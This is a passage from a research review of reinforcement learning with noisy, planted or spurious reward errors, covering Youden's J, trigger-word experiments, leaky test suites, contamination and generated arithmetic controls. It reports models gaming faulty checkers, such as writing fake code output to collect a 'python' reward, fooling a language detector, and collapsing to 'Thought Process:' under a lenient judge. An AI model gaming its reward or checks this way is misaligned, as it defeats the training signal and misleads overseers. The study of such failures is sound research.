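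The kind of reward error matters as well as the rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on something else in the problem or the response, such as a particular word. A model can learn to cause or avoid systematic errors, so their rates can change during training, while the rates of random errors, which it cannot learn to cause, stay constant.

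Random and systematic errors are both easy to add. For random errors, the program flips each correct reward with a set probability. For systematic errors, it changes the reward based on whether the response contains a chosen word or how far the answer is from the truth. The underlying checker has to be nearly perfect, because its own mistakes add to the deliberate ones. If it already rejects 10 per cent of right answers and the researcher withholds 20 per cent of the remaining rewards, the false negative rate is 28 per cent.

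### The factor J

Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With random errors, a right answer earns 1 − β on average and a wrong one earns α. Both cases fit one formula:

$$\mathbb E[r\mid c]=\alpha+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,c$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant α. What remains is the signal from a perfect checker multiplied by

$$J=1-\alpha-\beta$$

J is also called Youden's index. With 20 per cent false positives and 10 per cent false negatives, right answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so J is 0.7. In a large group with half the answers right, the mean reward is 0.55. Right answers average 0.35 above the mean and wrong ones 0.35 below it. With a perfect checker, both gaps would be 0.5, so the training signal has the same direction but 70 per cent of the strength.

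GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which random errors change. The average advantage is then J/σ higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For the same error rates and a large group, this difference is as follows.

| Share of answers right | Gap, perfect checker | Gap, J = 0.7 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.50 | 1.48 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.70 |
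| 95% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 0.45 |

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this gap into a prediction about a whole training run. In their simplest model, each response to a problem is either right or wrong. If p is the probability of a wrong response and η the learning rate, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model learns. When J is below zero, p rises towards 1. When J is zero, p does not change on average. A fair coin toss has a J of 0, as does a checker that accepts 80 per cent of answers whether or not they are right. An inverted reward has a J of −1.

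On this account, random errors with a positive J slow learning but do not change the final result. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed, but this can be far too optimistic late in training. Their late-stage formulas imply that, with α at 20 per cent and β at 10 per cent, cutting the share of wrong answers from 1 to 0.1 per cent takes about nine times as many updates as with a perfect checker. A run with a fixed training budget can therefore finish with a lower score even if the theory is correct.

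They tested the predictions on Python programming problems, training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO for 1,410 steps and averaging five runs per setting. The model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems before training.

| J | False positives (%) | False negatives (%) | Solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 14.6 |
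| 0 | 50 | 50 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 60 | 50 | 0.16 |

The direction of change fits the theory in every row. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up. The collapse at J = −0.1 is also surprisingly large, since a J so close to zero should act slowly. They suggest that some responses grew too long and scored zero, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

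The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because σ differs. With errors of only one kind, J/σ is smaller for false positives while the model is right less than half the time, and smaller for false negatives once it is right more than half the time. The programming model stayed well below half correct and, as this predicts, false positives did more harm than false negatives.

### Planted errors in decimal sums

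Egashira and colleagues ran the most thorough test on generated arithmetic. They used a generator from Reasoning Gym that produces sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and set the difficulty so that correct rewards would raise accuracy from about 20 to 90 per cent. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems, with four responses to each.

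The table gives pass@1 on 500 further problems, with 16 responses to each.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random, 20% false positives | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Random, 50% false positives | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random, 20% false negatives | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Random, 50% false negatives | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
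| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |

The researchers conclude that random errors mainly delay training. This describes Qwen well, but OLMo finished 13.5 points short with 50 per cent false negatives. For OLMo, false negatives did more harm than false positives with the same J, as the formula predicts for a model that is usually right. For Qwen, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

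Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every response that a language detector classified as English. It rejected nearly all correct answers at first, so J started close to zero, yet both models improved. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that made the detector misclassify its responses.

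Systematic false positives were much more damaging. For a true answer of 79.637, a 10 per cent tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. Within about 50 steps, almost all of the models' answers fell inside the tolerance and received the same reward, and learning stalled. The graded reward for RandomCalculation also gives credit for rough answers, but it gives more for closer ones, so models still have an incentive to improve.

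Accepting fewer wrong answers did not always help. When the researchers kept only the half of the tolerated range on one side of the true value, the initial false positive rate fell but the results got worse, especially for OLMo, presumably because a one-sided range teaches the model to aim too high or too low.

The untrained scores in the table come from sampling at a temperature of 1, the setting used in training. At 0.6, untrained Qwen scores 53.3 per cent, so changing the temperature alone gives about half of the gain from correct rewards. The "Certainly" run finished only 11 points above that score. The collapse in the "python" run is clear against either baseline.

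Results were also similar across three seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model was a partial exception. It never wrote "python", so that reward error had no effect on it, but it collapsed under most tolerances for approximate answers.

### Why "python" was worse than "Certainly"

J cannot explain the collapse. A checker that makes only false positives has a β of 0, so its J cannot fall below zero. If 2 of 100 responses contain "python" and are wrong, and 20 of the other 98 are right, the false positive rate is 2 in 80, or 2.5 per cent, and J is 0.975. But responses containing "python" always earn the reward, while the others earn it only about a fifth of the time. Training therefore favours responses containing "python", and the false positive rate rises as they become more common.

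The effect of rewarding a word depends on the behavior that comes with it. Models rewarded for "Certainly" mostly opened with it and then did the arithmetic properly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code they could not run and made up its output. In the printed example, the model gives −33.054 when the correct answer is 79.637. Writing code this way was associated with correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, so the same habit can raise accuracy in one model and lower it in another.

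Egashira and colleagues measure this association with what they call conditional advantage. They score responses with the true checker, calculate the advantages and average them over S_t, the set of responses that contain trigger t:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i)$$

In a group of four with two right answers, the true advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the trigger appears in both right responses and one wrong one, C(t) is 1/3. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than average.

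They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word trigger. Every trigger appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of the untrained model's responses. The paper gives four examples.

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1 | 68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1 | 72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9 | 89 |
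| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8 | 2 |

Common triggers associated with wrong answers caused collapse. For example, the model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions. Rarer ones tended to disappear because correct answers without them also earned rewards and replaced them. Triggers associated with right answers spread whether they were common or rare, and accuracy then levelled off.

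Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as a single predictor, conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues treat the two as separate factors, which their examples support. Ordered from the most negative product to the most positive, the examples have final accuracies of 2, 89, 72 and 68 per cent. Accuracy is highest when the product is slightly below zero, so it neither rises nor falls consistently as the product increases. Even the two-factor account describes only one model on one task, with a single run per trigger.

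Making the trigger less reliable can prevent models from exploiting it. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only half of the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with correct rewards. At 80 per cent, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first and then partly recovered. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50 per cent to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses the true checker and does not depend on how often the trigger earns an undeserved reward.

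A simpler explanation is that doing the arithmetic came to earn more reward than relying on the trigger. At the 50 per cent rate, a wrong answer with "python" earned 0.5 on average, and a model that does the sums properly passes 50 per cent accuracy fairly early in training. At the 80 per cent rate, accuracy takes longer to exceed the trigger's average reward, and at 100 per cent it never can. This explanation fits all three results, though the researchers did not test it.

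Occasional correct rewards also helped. Using the true checker on one step in ten largely fixed the stalled runs, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

Real checkers can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies wrong programs that pass an existing set of tests.

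Unlike the arithmetic study, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examines reward errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report that such leaky tests inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on held-out problems. They also describe a language-model judge that accepted stock opening phrases. After training with this judge, 94 per cent of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

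### Flipped rewards on ordinary maths problems

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) got an earlier and more optimistic result with established maths problems. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems with PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a second trained model's prediction. They flipped the rewards for every response to a randomly chosen share f of the problems, so both error rates equal f and J is 1 − 2f.

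With 40 per cent of questions flipped, J is only 0.2, yet the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 72.02 per cent, compared with a peak of 75.85 per cent without flips. With 50 per cent flipped, J is zero and training failed. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated far fewer flips. Its accuracy fell to zero with 30 per cent flipped, although a J of 0.4 should only slow learning.

The low starting score makes the Qwen result look better than it is. Wu and colleagues measured 67.6 per cent for the same untrained model on MATH-500 without a chat template. The noisy run achieved about 95 per cent of the gain from clean rewards when measured from 5 per cent, but only a little over half (4.4 of 8.3 points) when measured from 67.6 per cent. The comparison is rough because the test settings differ, but much of the rise from 5 per cent was probably recovery from a bad prompt.

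In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for phrases such as "First I need to" and ignored the answer. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21 per cent before the responses grew too long to finish, less than two points below the run with 40 per cent of rewards flipped. Training failed when 50 per cent were flipped, so some information about correctness evidently mattered, but very little was enough to reach 70 per cent.

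Lv and colleagues attribute Llama's collapse to weaker reasoning, and low accuracy could make the same J less useful. When 30 per cent of rewards are flipped, a response with no readable answer receives an average reward of 0.3. A readable answer receives 0.3 + 0.4a on average, where a is the model's accuracy. The average is 0.54 at 60 per cent accuracy but 0.34 at 10 per cent, only 0.04 more than for an unreadable answer, so the reward does little to keep the weaker model answering in the required form. Counting Llama's readable answers would show whether this happened.

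Contamination is another possible reason for the difference. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B answered 27.8 per cent of MATH-500 problems correctly from 60 per cent of their text, while Llama 3 scored low on such tests. If training with noisy rewards mainly helped Qwen recall memorised answers, its tolerance of errors would be weak evidence that models can learn from an unreliable checker.

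An experiment could separate contamination from skill by training both models on newly generated arithmetic problems, from the same starting accuracy, and flipping between 0 and 50 per cent of the rewards, with several seeds at each level. If Qwen still tolerated 40 per cent of rewards being flipped, memorised answers could not be the reason. If Llama tolerated 30 per cent under these conditions, its earlier collapse probably came from problems that were too hard for it.

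The experiment should also compare flipping the rewards for all responses to a question with flipping the rewards for single responses. Lv and colleagues argue that flips of single responses hardly matter. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of programming tasks that found the opposite. In that study, flipping 10 per cent of single responses reduced performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping all responses for up to 15 per cent of questions reduced it by at most 2 points.

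On decimal sums it could not have memorised, Qwen3 lost less than four points with 50 per cent random false positives or false negatives, so a model can tolerate moderate random error without contamination. But J was 0.5 in those runs, while Lv and colleagues' most striking result is at a J of 0.2. Neither study tested random errors that severe on fresh arithmetic.

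## How far generated arithmetic stands in for other reasoning

The cleanest comparisons of correct and random rewards use arithmetic, which is a small part of mathematics. Their results apply to other problems only if those problems require similar abilities. Some experiments test this directly, but almost all of them use only correct rewards.

### What a bare expression leaves out

An expression from RandomCalculation specifies every operation and its order, so the model only has to follow the brackets and calculate accurately. It doesn't have to interpret a story or choose a method.

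Competition questions often have the opposite balance. One question from AIME 2025, which Clay and colleagues used in a training experiment, asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$$

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. A solver who thinks of factoring needs very little arithmetic and avoids checking all 40,401 pairs.

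Generated arithmetic also leaves out proofs. A program can check an arithmetic answer by comparing the final number with a reference, but a theorem can have many valid proofs, so a checker has to judge every step of the one the model wrote.

The model's task can be much harder than the generator's. For example, a program can instantly multiply two large primes and ask the model to recover them from the product. But the generator needs a procedure for producing the reference answer, and nobody has one for an unsolved research problem, so these controls give no direct evidence about such work.

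### What long decimals add

RandomCalculation also tests the ability to carry many digits through a long calculation, which most mathematics hardly requires. In its ten-step example, the last bracket is 41/6 + 12/7, or 8.547619 to six places, and the model has to multiply it by about 753.83. If the model rounds the bracket to 8.55 and does everything else perfectly, its answer is off by about 1.8 and earns a reward just under 0.5. The reward therefore barely distinguishes this rounding from a missed step, such as forgetting to add 94/2.

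Counting the steps in a problem hides the added difficulty of longer numbers. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes four single-digit multiplications, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100, but each full multiplication counts as one step. If a model got each single-digit multiplication right 99.9 per cent of the time and made no other errors, it would get the shorter problem right 99.6 per cent of the time and the longer one 90.5 per cent. A language model doesn't have to multiply this way, but longer numbers give any method more chances to fail.

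A model with a working calculator would do little more than copy a bare expression into it, but a word problem would still require the model to decide what to calculate. Researchers who want to study reasoning should therefore use small numbers and whole-number answers, and make problems harder by adding relationships between quantities.

### How small errors compound

If a model gets each operation right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes n operations correctly with probability pⁿ.

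| Accuracy per operation | 5 operations | 10 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 12.2% |

Raising the accuracy of each operation from 95 to 99 per cent adds 30 percentage points on ten-operation problems. The same improvement helps much less where calculation is not the main obstacle. Suppose a competition problem needs three operations, and the model finds a suitable method 40 per cent of the time. The model's score then rises only from 34 to 39 per cent. A reward that greatly improves accuracy on long expressions could therefore improve competition scores by too little for a 30-question exam to detect.

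A model's errors are not independent. If a model gets every operation right on half of the problems and 90 per cent of operations right on the other half, its average accuracy per operation is 95 per cent, but it solves 67 per cent of ten-operation problems, rather than the 60 per cent expected if errors were independent. A model that checks its work can also recover from a mistake. The formula predicts that accuracy falls from the first step onwards, but Wu and colleagues found that, without the chat template, the Qwen2.5 models did best at three steps. Something other than compounding errors must have lowered the scores on the shortest problems.

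Longer problems can also change how a model approaches them. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on matrix rank problems, which can be solved by a fixed procedure. They had another model label each part of the working as a calculation, a guess about the answer or something else. Calculation fell from about 65 per cent of the text at the easiest level to less than 40 per cent at the seventh, while the share of guesses rose. The calculations were more accurate at the harder levels, so arithmetic mistakes don't fully explain the fall in accuracy. This evidence covers one task and a model from early 2025, but it is a good reason to read the responses before attributing a low score to compounding errors.

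### Harder problems, combined skills and new methods

*OMEGA* also tests how far training on generated problems generalizes. It uses about 40 problem templates from arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems at a time, then tested it on problems that were harder than the training problems, combined two skills it had practised separately, or required a new method.

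| Change from training to test | Result on the practised kind of problem | Result on the changed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Harder logic-grid puzzles | Up 61 points | Up 53 points |
| Harder geometry | Up 31 points | Up 8 points |
| Two skills combined | Often above 69% after training | Little or no gain in most cases |
| New method for matrix rank | Up 56 points | Down 30 points, from 70% |
| New method, other tasks | Substantial gains | Mostly near zero after training |

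One of the tests of new methods involves polynomial equations. In training, the model can solve cubic equations by trying a list of possible fractions. The test includes

$$x^5+10x^3+20x-4=0$$

which has no rational solution. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns it into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, a quadratic equation in t⁵. One solution is t⁵ = 8, which gives x ≈ 0.196. More practice at trying fractions doesn't lead to this substitution.

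Training did not always improve accuracy even on harder problems of the same kind. On greatest common divisors, training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy on the third from 6 to 10 per cent, but training on the first four levels left accuracy on the fifth unchanged at 3 per cent.

These results make it risky to generalise from one template. If correct rewards beat random ones on five-step expressions, they may well do so on six-step ones, but it is much less certain that they would help a model combine arithmetic with geometry. Some of the changed problems may also have been too hard to show any benefit. All the runs used correct rewards, so adding random-reward runs would show how much of the gain on harder problems depends on feedback about correctness.

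### Countdown and the need to search

The number puzzle Countdown uses the same four operations as RandomCalculation but makes the model find the expression. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Checking this solution takes three easy operations, but finding it means searching among up to 7,680 ways to arrange all four numbers, three operators and the brackets, many of them equivalent.

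Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown using PPO with the same settings. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent.

The researchers trace the gap to habits that Qwen already had, especially checking its results and abandoning attempts that weren't working. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama on worked examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, during which it then matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with empty or meaningless working left Llama at roughly 30 to 35 per cent, even when they were as long as the useful ones, so longer responses alone don't explain the improvement.

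Gandhi and colleagues' examples with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones if they showed the same habits. This is similar to Shao and colleagues' explanation for gains from majority-incorrect rewards, that a response with a wrong answer can still contain mostly sound working. The two cases are only partly alike, because another model wrote Gandhi and colleagues' examples, and Llama learned from them directly before receiving any rewards. The reward in the later training still depended on solving the puzzle.

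*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) similarly reports that Llama-3.2-3B learned Countdown faster after fine-tuning on conversational reasoning than on monologues. Both studies suggest that the reward's effect depends on habits that a model has little reason to use when evaluating a bare expression. Backtracking is useful when an attempt misses the target, but a bare expression has no target to check an answer against. A reward control on Countdown would therefore usefully complement one on RandomCalculation. It would use equally fresh problems and simple arithmetic, but random updates would have different habits to strengthen.

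### From generated problems to established tests

Stojanovski and colleagues tested transfer more directly by training two instruct models on a mixture of generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, then evaluating them on GSM8K and on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. They trained Qwen for 600 steps and Llama for 800. The last column below treats the two scores as independent.

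| Model | Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GSM8K | 77.1 | 77.6 | +0.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.7 | +0.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | 45.1 | 46.2 | +1.1 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MATH | 48.5 | 58.2 | +9.7 | 0.9 |

Only Qwen's gain on MATH is clearly larger than the test noise. The two GSM8K gains, which Stojanovski and colleagues call modest but consistent, are half a point each and are weak evidence of any effect.

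Qwen may have improved on MATH because it became better at mathematics. It may also have learned to format its answers properly, since the training reward included a bonus for format. Better formatting could help more on MATH than on GSM8K, because the GSM8K prompts contained eight solved examples to copy and the MATH prompts contained none. Contamination is also possible, since both tests are older than the models and other Qwen2.5 models can complete many MATH-500 problems from partial text. Training with format-only rewards on the same generated problems, then testing on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, would help to separate these explanations.

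The transfer between categories within Reasoning Gym is larger but also ambiguous. None of the cross-category runs trained on arithmetic alone, but training on other categories improved arithmetic. Training on algebra raised the arithmetic score from 29.6 to 46.1 per cent, and training on algorithmic tasks raised it to 45.2 per cent. Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points, even though the model stopped improving at the games early. Because such different kinds of training gave similar gains, a shared cause such as better formatting or more complete working is at least as plausible as the transfer of a particular mathematical skill.

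Evidence about newer tests comes mainly from training on ordinary maths problems, as in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, so it is unclear whether practice on generated arithmetic improves performance on new competition problems.

### Whether different tests rank the rewards alike

Correct rewards did best on MATH-500, both AIME sets, RandomCalculation and, on average, the synthetic word problems. This agreement is less informative than it looks, because rewarding right answers should work best on any test where training can improve the model.

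The order of the rewards below first place varies. In Shao and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format reward gained 7.6 points less than the random reward on MATH-500 but did equally well on AIME 2024. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* found small gains on LiveMathBench that hardly differed between rewards.

Some of these comparisons also confound differences between tests with differences in training. A proper comparison would train the same model under each reward, with several seeds per reward, and score every resulting checkpoint on generated arithmetic, rewritten benchmark problems and new competition questions.

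Such a comparison should also include tasks outside mathematics, because a model that fails to learn arithmetic from rewards may still learn other tasks from them. Mao and colleagues found that OLMo-2 could learn their lookup task at a checkpoint where correct rewards still did little to improve its arithmetic.

### Models trained from scratch on known problems

A researcher who controls all of a model's training data can study transfer without guessing what the model has already seen. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of synthetic maths problems.

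Each problem starts as a graph of which quantities depend on which others. A program then turns the graph into a story, such as one about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The same calculation can appear in different stories, so the researchers can vary reading and arithmetic separately. They count a solution as right only if its final answer and all the required steps match the graph. This is stricter than checking the final answer alone, but it requires a known graph, which a proof with many possible routes does not have.

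In one experiment, researchers pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO to 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the model's first attempt but not pass@128, so the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 per cent when the GRPO samples had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range.

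This is better evidence that correct rewards can expand the range of problems a model solves than a rise in single-attempt accuracy would be. But the longer problems combined operations the model had already learned. Zhang and colleagues describe useful training problems as those the model usually fails but sometimes solves. These problems also produce informative groups under GRPO.

A second experiment tested transfer between story contexts. The pretraining data included problems of every length in one context but only two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used both contexts equally. The model learned to solve harder problems in the second context, even those with 20 operations, when that context made up 1 per cent of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1 per cent or none.

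A model can therefore fail to transfer an arithmetic skill because it doesn't know the new setting. Even "sparse" exposure may mean a lot of text, since 1 per cent of this pretraining set is 100 million tokens if the percentages refer to tokens. Commercial models have seen most everyday settings many times, so unfamiliarity probably limits transfer more in specialised subjects than in stories about zoos.

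These experiments did not use random rewards, but their method is well suited to testing them. Researchers could pretrain two otherwise identical models, add a set of test problems and answers to the training data of only one, and then train both with random rewards. If only the contaminated model improved on those problems, recall would be the obvious explanation. However, both models might fail to improve. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, even SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, showed no large gains from random rewards.

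### Choosing between controls

Other controls keep the test closer to ordinary mathematics. Tests newer than the model rule out copying from its training data if the questions are original. But if a model answers half of the 30 questions in an AIME set, its score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and sampling each question repeatedly does not remove the uncertainty from having so few questions. A new exam can also be harder than the old one, and it is soon older than the latest models.

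Rewritten benchmark problems match difficulty much better. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) introduced a well-known set. According to *LPDS* (2026), it has 100 templates, each based on a different GSM8K problem, with a worked procedure and constraints on the values. A program changes the names, numbers and other details, so the answer is new, but the model may still remember the method. Sun and colleagues object that changing the numbers often leaves the solution path the same.

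Rewritten problems are useful for studying contamination because they are similar to the originals. Suppose random-reward training raises a model's score by 20 points on the original problems and by 5 on rewritten versions of similar difficulty. Recall of answers would then be a natural explanation for most of the gain. Differences in training cannot explain the gap, because the same trained model is tested on both sets.

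When a model's training data is open, as with OLMo, researchers can search it directly for test problems. The search has to cover trillions of tokens and can miss a translation or a reworded copy. But it can show that a model was trained on a particular type of problem, a possibility that generating a fresh instance does not rule out. Mao and colleagues themselves warn that generating problems from templates does not guarantee that they were absent from a large corpus.

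| Control | Main strength | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Generated arithmetic | Unlimited problems with adjustable difficulty | Omits most choices of method and may reward digit accuracy |
| Tests newer than the model | Realistic problems | Few questions, uneven difficulty and a short useful life |
| Rewritten benchmark problems | Close match to the original test | Templates take work, and the method may be familiar |
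| Open training data | Researchers can look for earlier exposure | Large searches, missed paraphrases and few suitable models |
| Pretraining on known data | Researchers decide exactly what the model sees | Small models and an artificial language environment |

Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. By that measure, pretraining a seven-billion-parameter model on 3.9 trillion tokens, about as many as were used to pretrain OLMo-2, takes about 27,000 times as much compute as one of Zhang and colleagues' runs. Small models are therefore the practical choice for testing a mechanism with full control. Rewritten problems are better for explaining a gain on an existing benchmark, and generated arithmetic is most useful for comparing rewards, since it easily supplies enough problems for many runs.

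### Larger models

The main comparisons of correct and random rewards used models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Chen et al. and Egashira et al. also tested models with 32 billion parameters, but even these results are a weak basis for predicting how the leading models of 2026 would respond.

A larger model could change the result in either direction. It may have more valid methods for random updates to bring out, but it may also have memorised more answers. Gandhi and colleagues found that, before any reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-70B showed useful reasoning habits more often than the 3-billion-parameter version, although it still rarely backtracked. They did not train the larger model on Countdown, so it is unknown whether those habits would have helped it learn.

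Arithmetic may also become too easy. If a model gets 99.9 per cent of operations right, the compounding formula implies that a problem would need about 690 operations to bring its score down to 50 per cent. Such a problem would mainly test whether the model could keep its place in a long calculation. Harder searches, or word problems with more relationships to work out, would be better ways to raise the difficulty.

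Feedback from earlier training can also make results harder to interpret, which is why Mao and colleagues left post-trained checkpoints out of their main study. Most leading models have already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and their developers may have used the same public generators that researchers use for controls. Such a model might be very familiar with the type of problem, even if each generated problem is new to it. The most informative large-scale control would start from a base model that hasn't been through this training, and for closed models only the developer can do that.
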